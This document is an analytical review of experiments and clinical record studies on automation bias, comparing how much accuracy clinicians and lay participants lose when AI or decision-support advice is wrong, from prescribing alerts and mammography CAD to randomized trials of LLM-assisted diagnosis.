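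Attitudes may also predict behaviour poorly, as they did for the radiologists Gaube and colleagues tested. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares a sample from the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public on an identification task. In easy cases where the AI gave wrong advice, the analysis found no clear link between people's beliefs about AI and whether they followed the advice. The West Point group had about 60% lower odds of following it than the public, even after adjusting for those beliefs, experience with AI and performance in practice rounds. An average attitude to AI, measured in a survey or a consumer experiment, can't replace a count of the errors people make when the AI is wrong.

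## Experiments that measure the accuracy lost when the AI is wrong

To count those errors, researchers need to know which advice is wrong. Some write the wrong advice themselves and present it as the output of an automated system. Others use a real system and analyze the cases it got wrong separately. Researchers can use either method to measure how much accuracy people lose, as long as they have a baseline for comparison, and the experiments differ a lot in the baseline they use.

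### False alerts and missing alerts

The prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues is unusual in having both baselines. Each of the 120 medical students prescribed for nine invented patients: three without decision support, three with correct support and three with faulty support. Every patient's list included one drug that was clearly dangerous for that patient. The faulty software gave no alert for the dangerous drug and a false alert for a safe one. Lyell and colleagues told the students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and to always check them against the system's built-in drug reference.

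When the decision support missed a dangerous drug, students' accuracy was 28.7 percentage points lower than with no advice and 69.5 points lower than with correct advice. For false alerts, the two losses were almost equal, at 56.9 points against no advice and 59.0 against correct advice, because students rarely left out a safe drug unprompted and correct advice therefore had little to improve.

The study's design may have contributed to both losses. The faulty software made its two mistakes in the same scenario, and a student who had just dealt with a false alert may have felt that the search for the problem was over. A system that only missed problems might reduce accuracy less. Students also had to give a reason to override an alert, and leaving a drug out probably seemed the cautious choice. Only seven of the 120 students had any training in electronic prescribing. But they all had a reliable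 way to check every alert and were told to use it, and most still made the error.

### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

The largest losses quoted for image reading come from *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023). In the study, 27 radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious the image looks. The supposed AI was right in all ten training cases, then suggested the wrong category for 12 of the next 40 mammograms. Among the least experienced radiologists, accuracy was about 60 percentage points lower when the suggestion was wrong than when it was right. Among the most experienced, who averaged more than 15 years in the job according to Inside Precision Medicine, it was 37 points lower.

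All three groups were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right. Without help, the less experienced radiologists would probably have done worse than the others, so the right suggestions probably helped them more. Some of their extra loss when the suggestion was wrong would then reflect the loss of that help. Their average bias towards wrong suggestions is better evidence that they deferred more. When the wrong suggestion overstated the suspicion, this bias was 4.0 for the least experienced radiologists, 2.4 for the middle group and 1.2 for the most experienced. *Augmentation or erosion?* classes simulated reading experiments as a "signal", meaning a source of hypotheses and not a demonstration.

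In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists look for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall) on 20 brain scans, with and without commercial AI software, at least four weeks apart. The software itself raised at least one false alarm on ten of the scans. The three least experienced radiologists were certain that there was no aneurysm at the falsely marked spot in 19 of 30 ratings without the AI, but in only seven with it. The figure fell from 18 to 14 for the three moderately experienced radiologists and stayed at 19 for the three most experienced.

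That is a loss of 40 points for the beginners and none for the experts, but this measure counts only confident right answers. Someone who moved from "certainly not present" to "likely not present" was still right. The beginners also recommended a follow-up MRI for 21 of the false alarms instead of nine, so some of the change had practical consequences. Two of the radiologists said they would feel obliged to follow up an AI finding for legal reasons even if they doubted it, so an extra scan doesn't necessarily mean the AI changed anyone's mind about the image. Over all 20 scans, though, the beginners found every aneurysm with the AI and only 69% without it.

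### A biased model and a poor one

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested what happens when a model has a systematic flaw. Clinicians at hospitals in 13 US states judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused a patient's breathing failure. According to The Hospitalist, 226 saw the AI's predictions with explanations and 231 saw the predictions alone. Each clinician worked through nine written cases, and HealthDay (2023) reports that two of these came without AI to establish a baseline.

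Jabbour and colleagues found that accuracy fell by 11.3 points from that baseline when the predictions came from a systematically biased model, and rose by 4.4 points with a standard model and its explanations. The 15.7-point gap between the two models doesn't measure the loss relative to correct advice, because a standard model makes mistakes too. The 11.3 points may understate how readily clinicians followed the biased predictions. Accuracy covers judgements about all three diseases, so if a biased model was misleading about only one of them, the loss for that disease was larger.

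The explanations highlighted the parts of the X-ray that the model had used. In the biased models, these were plainly irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that seeing this didn't help clinicians recover the lost accuracy. This is discouraging for anyone who expects explanations to expose a bad model, though the study tested only one kind, a marked image with no words.

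*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) reports the smallest loss. The experiment used a real classifier that had performed well on laboratory test images but misclassified nine of the 21 hospital examinations used. The 94 participants (54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones) each judged up to three examinations for signs of injury or disease, first alone, then with a heatmap of the image areas the classifier had relied on, and finally with the classifier's decision. When that decision was wrong, accuracy fell by 4.8 percentage points overall (from 62.3% to 57.5%), by 9.6 points among students and by 4.3 among qualified radiographers.

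These figures are uncertain. Only 92 final judgements concerned examinations that the classifier got wrong, and Rainey and colleagues report significant changes only for examinations where it was right and for those that showed an abnormality. The first answers were about single images and the final ones about whole examinations, so they aren't fully comparable. Participants also had limited accuracy to lose, because before any feedback they answered a yes-or-no question correctly only 52% of the time. Of the participants, 43% viewed the X-rays on a phone.

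Participants working alone did better on the examinations that the classifier got wrong (62.3% correct) than on those it got right (49.2%). Seeing the classifier's correct verdicts raised their accuracy on the examinations it got right to 62.6%. The loss from wrong verdicts is therefore 5.1 points against the correct-advice baseline, almost the same as the 4.8 points against the no-advice baseline of participants' own first answers. For students, the loss is smaller against the correct-advice baseline (7.9 points) than against the no-advice baseline (9.6 points). The correct-advice baseline usually gives the larger loss, but it may not when an AI fails on cases that people find easy.

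### Rejecting the advice and still losing accuracy

All of these experiments measure how often people are right. Many others measure how often people accept wrong advice, and the two measures can give very different impressions of the same people. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked 150 members of the public in Spain to judge three defendants from witness statements, with help from a fictitious AI. The AI was right about the first two defendants and wrong about the third. For each case, 76 people saw the AI's assessment, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgement. The other 74 gave their own judgement first.

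People who had already seen the wrong assessment judged the third case correctly 36.8% of the time, compared with 66.2% for those who hadn't yet seen it, a loss of 29.4 points. Only 25 of the 150 people (17%) accepted the wrong assessment, so the acceptance rate alone would make the automation bias look mild.

The answer scale explains how both can be true. People could rate the probability of guilt as high, medium or low, and the AI always said high or low. Of the 76 people who saw the AI first, 15 accepted its wrong assessment and 26 changed it to the right answer. The remaining 35 must have chosen "medium", which neither matched the AI's assessment nor fit the evidence. The other group did much the same once they saw the AI. Of its 74 people, 49 were right on their own and 32 were right after seeing the wrong assessment, a drop of 23 percentage points.

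In their review, Romeo and Conti write that people who saw the AI first were more likely to agree with it when it was wrong. This first experiment found a clear difference in accuracy, but only 15 people in one group and 10 in the other accepted the AI's wrong answer, which Agudo and colleagues considered too few to analyse.

In a second experiment, 260 people judged nine cases, three of which had a wrong AI assessment. The evidence was less ambiguous, and people rated the probability of guilt from 0 to 100. When the statements pointed to innocence but the AI suggested guilt, the average rating was 28.2 among people who had seen the AI's assessment, compared with 18.1 among those who hadn't. The wrong advice raised the average by about ten points, but it stayed well on the side of innocence. This shift in estimated probability isn't comparable to a 29-point loss of accuracy.

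This partial movement towards a number or a verdict is called anchoring. Rosbach and colleagues measured it separately from automation bias in their pathology experiment. Their 28 experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells, and an estimate counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, a threshold that matters for genetic testing. If the true figure is 35%, an expert who first says 40%, sees 20% from the AI and settles on 30% has moved halfway towards the AI but is still right. An expert who starts at 30%, sees 14% and settles on 22% has also moved halfway but is now below the threshold, so only this second case is a negative consultation.

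Rosbach and colleagues estimated that the AI's number had a weight of 0.44 in the final estimate, and the expert's own first estimate 0.55. The experts therefore seemed to move nearly halfway towards the AI on average, but their right answers became wrong (a "negative consultation") in only 7% of all cases. Time pressure raised the AI's weight from 0.41 to 0.48 but didn't change the number of negative consultations, which was 19 out of 280 with or without it. The errors in those cases appeared to be larger under time pressure, averaging 27.8 percentage points compared with 19.4 without it.

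The weight of 0.44 probably overstates the AI's influence. The experts looked at each image again when they made their second estimate, and both they and the AI were estimating the same true percentage, so their estimates would be correlated even if the experts had ignored the AI. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that such weights are hard to interpret when a person and an adviser share the same information. No group estimated twice without the AI, so it isn't clear how much of the change in the experts' estimates would have happened anyway.

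Whether the AI appears to have helped also depends on the measure. The AI reduced the experts' average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when they had no time pressure. But of the answers that crossed the threshold to match the AI, 38 changed from right to wrong and 29 from wrong to right.

### Results that don't convert

Some large and recent experiments give no figure for lost accuracy. Campagner and colleagues analysed more than 15,000 decisions by 330 clinicians in four medical studies, which included MRI scans, ECGs and X-rays. They express bias as odds ratios. For automation bias, they divide the odds of wrongly deferring to the AI by the odds of rightly resisting it.

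In the invented X-ray example, 20 of 100 clinicians switch from right to wrong and 60 rightly keep their answer. The odds of switching are 20 to 80 and the odds of keeping are 60 to 40, and dividing the first by the second gives 0.17. Those clinicians lost 20 percentage points of accuracy, but a reader could easily take 0.17 for a trivial bias. The ratio is below 1 because people resisted more often than they gave in, and it can't be converted into a loss of accuracy without the underlying counts.

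For MRI scans, Campagner and colleagues report an equivalent ratio of 6.94 for the opposite mistake, self-anchoring bias. The odds of wrongly keeping one's own answer were about seven times the odds of rightly adopting the AI's. The main problem with those scans was too little reliance on the AI. The AI influenced decisions most for X-rays, scoring 0.27 on their index of influence.

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, studied whether physicians would discover an AI's mistake from experience. In two experiments, 223 physicians each treated 60 fictional patients with a fictional disease. An AI had labelled half the patients highly sensitive to a drug and the other half barely sensitive, but the labels were unrelated to their actual sensitivity. After each decision, the physician saw whether the patient recovered.

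In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. Physicians treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. At those rates, about 65% of the first group and 48% of the second would recover. The false labels alone would therefore create a 17-point gap in recovery between patients who were otherwise the same. In the second experiment, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug, but physicians still gave it to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others.

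The physicians also rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100.

| Experiment | Correct rating | Rating for "highly sensitive" patients | Rating for "barely sensitive" patients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drug works equally for all | 50 | 69.5 | 51.0 |
| Drug does nothing | 0 | 67.6 | 47.2 |

The labels can explain the differences of about 20 points between the last two columns, but not the whole overestimate of the useless drug, because people tend to overrate ineffective treatments when most patients recover anyway. The ratings for "highly sensitive" patients are also close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered, so some physicians may have just reported that percentage. In the first experiment, the physicians left an average of only about three of these 30 patients untreated, too few to learn what happens without the drug.

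Every physician saw labels, so there is no baseline for how they would have treated the patients without them. Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to the label may have been reasonable for a disease nobody had heard of. But after each case, every physician got the kind of outcome feedback that Berger and colleagues recommend, and it wasn't enough to correct the mistake.

Results on attitudes to AI were inconsistent in these experiments too. In the first of them, physicians' attitudes to AI did not predict how often they gave the drug, and neither did how reliable they thought AI was. Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, had 295 people judge whether 80 faces were real or synthetic, with guidance that was right only half the time. Among those who thought the guidance came from an AI, people with more positive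 attitudes to AI were worse at telling real faces from synthetic ones.

*Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot experiment mostly with nurses, reports that participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748), three times the rate in the first experiment by Agudo and colleagues. But an acceptance rate includes no comparison with accuracy without the AI, and the Spanish experiment shows that accuracy can fall a lot even when the acceptance rate is low.

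### The results on one scale

The table gives the percentage of right answers in each condition and the loss in percentage points. Cells are empty where the published figures can't be converted. The figures for Kim and colleagues include only confident right answers, so those losses would be smaller if hesitant right answers were included.

| Experiment and group | No advice | Right advice | Wrong advice | Loss, no-advice baseline | Loss, correct-advice baseline |
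| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lyell, dangerous drug caught | 50.9 | 91.7 | 22.2 | 28.7 | 69.5 |
| Lyell, safe drug prescribed | 92.6 | 94.7 | 35.7 | 56.9 | 59.0 |
| Dratsch, least experienced | | 79.7 | 19.8 | | 59.9 |
| Dratsch, moderately experienced | | 81.3 | 24.8 | | 56.5 |
| Dratsch, most experienced | | 82.3 | 45.5 | | 36.8 |
| Kim, least experienced | 63.3 | | 23.3 | 40.0 | |
| Kim, moderately experienced | 60.0 | | 46.7 | 13.3 | |
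| Kim, most experienced | 63.3 | | 63.3 | 0.0 | |
| Jabbour, biased model | | | | 11.3 | |
| Rainey, all participants | 62.3 | 62.6 | 57.5 | 4.8 | 5.1 |
| Rainey, students | 59.0 | 57.3 | 49.4 | 9.6 | 7.9 |
| Rainey, qualified radiographers | 68.6 | 65.2 | 64.3 | 4.3 | 0.9 |
| Agudo, first experiment | 66.2 | | 36.8 | 29.4 | |
| Rosbach | | | | | |
| Campagner | | | | | |
| Vinas | | | | | |

Excluding the subgroups, the losses in the last two columns range from 4.8 to 69.5 points. Using only the no-advice baseline narrows the range to between 4.8 and 56.9, which cuts the spread by a fifth, from about 65 points to 52. This comparison is crude because a range depends entirely on its two most extreme results, but it suggests that the choice of baseline doesn't explain most of the spread between these experiments. The rest comes from the people, the tasks, the kind of mistake, what each experiment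 counts as a right answer, and chance.

Within a single experiment the baseline can matter much more, as the 41-point gap between the two losses for dangerous drugs shows.

Comparisons between two experiments can mislead in the same way. The 60-point loss among the least experienced radiologists is more than five times the 11-point loss among the clinicians who had a biased model, but the first is measured against correct advice and the second against no advice. In the prescribing experiment, the loss against no advice was 41% of the loss against correct advice for dangerous drugs, and 96% for safe ones. Applying those percentages to the radiologists would give a loss against no advice of about 25 points or about 58, and Dratsch and colleagues have no unaided readings to show which is closer. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*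 reports a 14-point loss for physicians given flawed advice by a language model, but this is also measured against a group that received error-free advice.

For Agudo's first experiment, the published figures give only a range for the loss against the correct-advice baseline. Among the people who saw the AI's advice first, 63.2% were right about both of the defendants the AI was right about. Their average accuracy on those two cases was therefore between 63.2% (if everyone else got both wrong) and 81.6% (if everyone else got one right). The loss against this baseline was between 26 and 45 points, compared with 29 points against no advice.

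## Evidence from decision aids in routine clinical use

It is hard to tell whether wrong advice does as much harm in real clinics as in these experiments, partly because the opportunities for harm are rare. In the simulated mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues, the suggestion was wrong for 12 of 40 test images. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) covered 625,625 US screening mammograms, with only 3,159 breast cancers found within a year of screening, or about one for every 200 mammograms. If an aid left a fifth of those cancers unmarked, only about one mammogram in 1,000 could lead to that kind of omission error.

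Researchers studying routine care often don't know the correct diagnosis or treatment. They learn that a radiologist missed a cancer only if someone diagnoses it later, and a doctor who prescribes a drug on bad advice may never find out that the advice was bad. Once a clinic has installed an aid, it may also have no one working without it to serve as a comparison. Controlled trials provide a comparison group, but they usually report only average outcomes.

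### An average gain across 122 trials

*Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care* (Kwan, Lo and colleagues, 2020) pooled trials of software that prompts doctors on screen while they treat real patients, for example to order a vaccination or reconsider a drug. It excluded specialized diagnostic aids, such as those for medical imaging. The 122 trials covered 1,203,053 patients and 10,790 clinicians. On average, the software raised the share of patients who received the recommended care by 5.8 percentage points (95% interval 4.0 to 7.6). The median share without it was 39.4%, so a typical group with the software would reach about 45%.

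The effects varied widely, with an I-squared of 76%. In a quarter of the trials, the improvement was between 10 and 62 points. Gains were larger in children's medicine and where few patients had been getting the recommended care, but accounting for both barely changed the heterogeneity. Kwan and colleagues acknowledge that analysts generally shouldn't pool results that differ this much. They pooled them anyway to show how little we can learn from the trials about when such software is worthwhile.

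The average improvement of 5.8 points is a net figure, so it includes any harm from wrong advice but doesn't show how much. Suppose the software is right for 95% of patients. If wrong advice does no harm, right advice must improve care by 6.1 points to produce that average. If wrong advice worsens care by 28.7 points, the loss Lyell and colleagues measured when software missed a dangerous drug, the improvement from right advice must be 7.6 points.

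This calculation also assumes that the trials counted correct decisions, but they counted patients who received the care the software recommended. Following a recommendation that is wrong for a particular patient can therefore count as an improvement. Health outcomes would be a better check. In the 30 trials that reported some, such as whether patients reached a target blood pressure, the median improvement was only 0.3 points. Harm from wrong advice could have cancelled some of the benefit, but a simpler explanation is that much of the recommended care only weakly affects these outcomes.

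Software that made doctors acknowledge the advice and record a reason for departing from it improved care by 4.8 points more than software that didn't (interval 0.1 to 9.6). The students in the prescribing experiment also had to give a reason to override an alert, and most of them followed the false alerts. Making advice harder to reject may lead people to follow both good and bad advice more often, and the outcome measured in these trials doesn't distinguish between the two.

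Even so, doctors in the trials, working in routine practice, often seemed to ignore advice. More than half the patients in a typical group with the software still didn't get the recommended care. Kwan and colleagues suggest that one reason is alert fatigue, in which clinicians who see too many alerts become less receptive to them. Doctors who dismiss most alerts will make few commission errors, but they could still make omission errors if they assume that nothing is wrong when no alert appears.

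### Heart rhythms that the computer misread

A few researchers have searched medical records for cases where a decision aid was wrong. Schwartz, Link and colleagues (2023) cite one such study in *Black Box Warning* as evidence of automation bias. They write that clinicians accepted wrong computer diagnoses of atrial fibrillation in a quarter of cases, which led to unnecessary drugs in 10%. Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. Doctors often treat it with anticoagulants, which reduce clotting but can cause bleeding.

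In *Misdiagnosis of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences*, Bogun, Anh and colleagues (2004) checked 2,298 ECGs, from 1,085 patients, that a computer had interpreted as atrial fibrillation. The computer was wrong about 442 of the ECGs, which came from 382 patients. The physician who ordered the ECG failed to correct the mistake for 92 of these patients (24%). Thirty-nine patients (10%) then received inappropriate treatment, 90 had unnecessary tests, and 43 were given a final diagnosis of intermittent atrial fibrillation.

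Both quoted percentages are shares of the 382 patients with a wrong reading. The 39 patients who received inappropriate treatment are 42% of the 92 whose reading went uncorrected, and 3.6% of all 1,085. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* (Lindow, Kron and colleagues, 2019) gives the 42% as a share of "the patients", which readers could easily take to mean all 382.

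Every ECG in the study came with the computer's interpretation, so we don't know how often the same physicians would have misread the same traces without it. In the ECG experiments that Goddard pooled, doctors often made the same mistake as the computer even when they hadn't seen its interpretation, so some of the 92 uncorrected readings would probably have been wrong anyway.

Two later record studies found very different rates.

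| Study | Setting | Wrong computer readings | Left uncorrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bogun and colleagues | Hospital | 382 patients | 92 (24%) |
| Bae and colleagues | Hospital | 217 ECGs | 17 (8%) |
| Lindow and colleagues | Primary care | 77 patients | 36 (47%) |

The studies counted different things. Bae, Lee and colleagues (2012), in *Erroneous computer electrocardiogram interpretation of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences*, included 119 ECGs on which the computer had missed atrial fibrillation and 98 on which it had wrongly reported it. They also counted a mistake as corrected if a repeat computer reading put it right, so their low rate of uncorrected mistakes doesn't depend only on physicians' vigilance.

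Lindow and colleagues studied 89 patients in Swedish primary care whose ECGs a computer had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation or atrial flutter, a related rhythm. The records included the doctor's own interpretation in 77 cases, and in 36 of these the doctor accepted the computer's mistake. Twelve patients started anticoagulants as a result, although none had a major bleed. Several of the mistakes were hard to spot, and family doctors are less skilled at reading ECGs than cardiologists, who gave the right diagnosis in all nine cases where a doctor consulted one. But doctors who struggle with ECGs would also make more mistakes without the computer, so the higher rate in primary care doesn't necessarily mean more automation bias.

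Accepted mistakes were rare in this study. There were 36 among the 13,011 patients who had an ECG over six months, or about one for every 360 patients. The computer was right about the other 899 patients in whom it reported one of the two rhythms, but the records don't show how many of those diagnoses the doctors would have missed on their own.

### Computer-aided detection in mammography

Mammography offers a better comparison, because some US radiologists used computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks suspicious areas, and others didn't. Lehman and colleagues analysed data from 2003 to 2009 and found that radiologists' sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. Specificity was almost identical, at 91.6% with CAD and 91.4% without it.

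Among the 107 radiologists who read images both with and without CAD, sensitivity was 6.3 percentage points lower with CAD (83.3%) than without it (89.6%; odds ratio 0.53, confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97).

If CAD caused that loss, automation bias is a plausible explanation. Lehman and colleagues cite an experiment in which radiologists were less likely to report certain visible lesions if the software hadn't marked them. But they urge caution about their result because it comes from a subgroup. The typical radiologist in that group used CAD for 93% of mammograms, so the unaided readings may have been unusual. The analysis adjusted for patients' ages and a few other characteristics, but it couldn't rule out that radiologists used CAD more for difficult cases.

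The published sensitivities also combine cancers that the software marked with those it didn't. If it marks 80% of cancers, a 2-point fall in overall sensitivity could result from a 3-point gain on marked cancers and a 22-point loss on unmarked ones, or from a half-point gain and a 12-point loss.

A larger analysis, summarized by NEJM Clinician, covered 1.6 million mammograms at 90 centres, 25 of which used CAD. Sensitivity didn't change after centres introduced CAD. The recall rate (the share of women called back for more tests) rose from 8.4% to 8.9%, while specificity fell from 91.9% to 91.4%. The increase amounts to about one extra recall for every 200 women, and some of these recalls may have been commission errors.

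Radiologists clearly dismissed nearly all of the software's false marks. Lehman and colleagues estimate that, even on the most optimistic view, CAD would make 2,000 to 4,000 false marks in finding one extra cancer among 1,000 women. Yet the recall rate in their data was no higher with CAD than without it. This fits Moberg's explanation that false marks are often easy to reject, and suggests that omission errors are the greater concern with this kind of aid.

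Some evidence on CAD is favourable. AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* describes an analysis by Gromet in which CAD raised the sensitivity of a single reader and increased recalls only slightly. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography*, a randomized trial, concluded that one reader with CAD could be an alternative to two readers. But the trial replaced the second reader with CAD, so it can't show how CAD changed the first reader's performance.

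### Trials of AI in breast screening

Newer AI systems for mammography have done better than CAD. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, report on MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist read mammograms with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. Radiologists found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group. The number of false positives was almost the same (772 and 765), and the AI group required 44% fewer readings.

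Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the trial's final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Interval cancers are those that screening didn't detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. They found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a difference that chance could explain. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

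Neither publication reports outcomes separately for the cases the AI got wrong. Hernström and colleagues break down the detected cancers by type and stage, and Gommers and colleagues list sensitivity by age, breast density and type of cancer. The reported rates work out to about 82 interval cancers in the AI group. In some of these cases, a low AI score may have led a radiologist to overlook a visible cancer, but the overall results can't show how many.

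The trial deliberately used the scores to influence radiologists. Hernström and colleagues describe the aim as a "beneficial bias" that would lead radiologists to raise fewer false alarms when the score was low and miss fewer cancers when it was high. When a score is wrong, the same influence pushes a radiologist towards the wrong answer.

Radiologists were instructed to recall women with extra-high AI scores unless the finding was an obvious false positive, but they recalled only 38.9% of them. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* describes an analysis of another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, which suggests that radiologists relied less on an AI's flags than on a colleague's. The researchers warned that this may have led to too few recalls and missed cancers. Relying too little on the AI's flags is the opposite of a commission error, but these findings are little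 evidence of how radiologists respond when the AI fails to flag a cancer.

Kristina Lång, who leads the MASAI team, explains in Allegretto's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* that they are running the same AI on the control group's mammograms. This will show how radiologists without AI performed on mammograms with the same scores, a no-advice baseline that the published results lack. For mammograms with low scores, the comparison will be imperfect because the control group had two readers and the AI group only one, so extra missed cancers could be due to the loss of the second reader. For high scores, both groups had two readers, so a higher recall rate among healthy women in the AI group would be clearer evidence that wrong scores had misled the radiologists.

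## Large language models: pooled results and randomized trials

Screening software gives a radiologist a mark or a score, whereas a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, answers almost any question in ordinary sentences. People therefore now use LLMs for work that no earlier aid covered. In medicine alone, *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) found 4,609 peer-reviewed studies from January 2022 to September 2025. Few of them were randomized trials. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) reports 19 among the studies that used real-world data.

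### Average gains from working with a model

*The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy* (Tretow, Schwebel and colleagues, 2025) pooled 15 studies, published between January 2020 and June 2025, of physicians diagnosing with and without an LLM. The studies included 498 physicians and 7,274 case evaluations. Physicians were more accurate with an LLM (Hedges' g = 0.20, 95% interval 0.12 to 0.29). If individual scores have a standard deviation of 25 points, that is a gain of 5 points. The models included GPT-4, Google's diagnostic system AMIE, and MedFound-DX-PA, a model built for diagnosis. Both trainees and senior doctors benefited, but the size of the benefit varied substantially.

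*Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is based on a search up to June 28, 2025, so it can't include models released later. Ten studies qualified, but they measured such different outcomes that each average combines only two or three. Clinicians gave 1.59 times as many right answers with an LLM as without one, but the interval runs from 0.08 to 32.74. An interval that wide is typical when the t-distribution is used with only two studies, because the multiplier is 12.7 instead of the usual 1.96. With 1.96, the interval would be about 1.0 to 2.5. Scores for diagnosis and treatment decisions rose by an average of 4.9 points, with a prediction interval from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41.

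Wang and colleagues also report that LLMs improved the quality of clinical documents, but factual error rates stayed high, at about 26% to 36%. These rates don't measure how many false statements clinicians let through out of trust in the model. That would require knowing which errors came from the model and how many the clinicians would have made anyway.

The newest and largest synthesis is AutoAnalysis, in which Vaccaro and colleagues use AI agents to find papers, decide which qualify and extract the results. As of October 26, 2026, it contained 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on generative AI, covering all kinds of tasks.

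| Synthesis | Comparison | Evidence | Result (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tretow and colleagues | Diagnostic accuracy, with an LLM against without | 15 studies | g = 0.20 (0.12 to 0.29) |
| Wang and colleagues | Right answers, with an LLM against without | 2 studies | ratio 1.59 (0.08 to 32.74) |
| Wang and colleagues | Diagnosis and treatment score, with an LLM against without | 2 studies | 4.9 points (0.7 to 9.1) |
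| Vaccaro and colleagues | Any task, together against people alone | 420 papers | g = 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Vaccaro and colleagues | Any task, together against the better of the two | 54 experiments | g = −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

The gain of 0.53 may be too high. Smaller experiments in AutoAnalysis reported larger gains, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. Results also differed between experiments by much more than chance would explain (I-squared was 93%). Vaccaro and colleagues checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage and describe this as a sanity check.

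These averages all combine right and wrong advice, so people could still perform much worse than they would alone when the model is wrong. AutoAnalysis also excludes many experiments designed to measure this effect. It includes only papers that report how people performed alone and in which the advice came from a real generative model rather than from researchers imitating one.

### Planted errors in ChatGPT's advice

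In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues report a randomized trial that directly tested the effect of wrong advice. Between June and August 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on LLMs that included how to evaluate a model's answers critically. Twenty-two received ChatGPT-4o's unaltered recommendations, and the other 22 received a version with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Physicians could ignore the recommendations or use conventional sources alongside them. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT.

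The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025), describes the scoring. For each case, physicians list their top three diagnoses, with the findings for and against them, then name a preferred diagnosis and suggest up to three next steps. They get one point for each plausible diagnosis and up to two points for a fully correct response on the other parts. The total is converted to a percentage. Three graders scored the answers without knowing each physician's group.

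Physicians who received unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those who received flawed ones averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians misled about the diagnosis could still earn marks for sensible findings and next steps, which may have reduced the difference. On the preferred diagnosis alone, the scores were 90.5% and 76.1%, and the adjusted difference was 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6).

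The average loss probably understates the harm from a single wrong recommendation, because it appears to cover all six cases and only three had errors. If the group given flawed recommendations did as well as the other group on its three cases without errors, its loss on the other three was about 28 points. If the 30% or so who never consulted ChatGPT lost nothing, the loss among those who did was about 40 points. Both assumptions could be wrong, but the calculations show how a trial can dilute an effect by averaging over cases and people the errors couldn't have affected.

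The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so these losses are all relative to physicians who received correct advice. The physicians with flawed recommendations may still have done better overall than they would have done alone. Bentegeac and colleagues cite another trial by Qazi and colleagues, also after a course in AI literacy, in which physicians scored 71.4% with an LLM and 42.6% without one. The cases in that trial may have been harder, so we can't use 42.6% as the score for the missing group. But if unaided physicians would have scored anywhere near that on these six cases, they did better with ChatGPT even though it made errors in half of them. The trial with flawed recommendations is good evidence that training and free choice don't prevent physicians from being misled, but it doesn't show whether they would have been better off without the model.

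### How many right answers people give up

Other randomized trials included a group without an LLM, but mostly reported overall accuracy. In Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, physicians with access to an LLM scored only 2 points higher than those with conventional resources, a difference that chance could explain, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than either group. Everett and colleagues found that physicians were 85% and 82% accurate with two ways of working with AI and 75% accurate with conventional resources, while the AI alone was 90% accurate. These results show that physicians passed up a lot of good advice, but overall accuracy doesn't measure how often they accepted bad advice.

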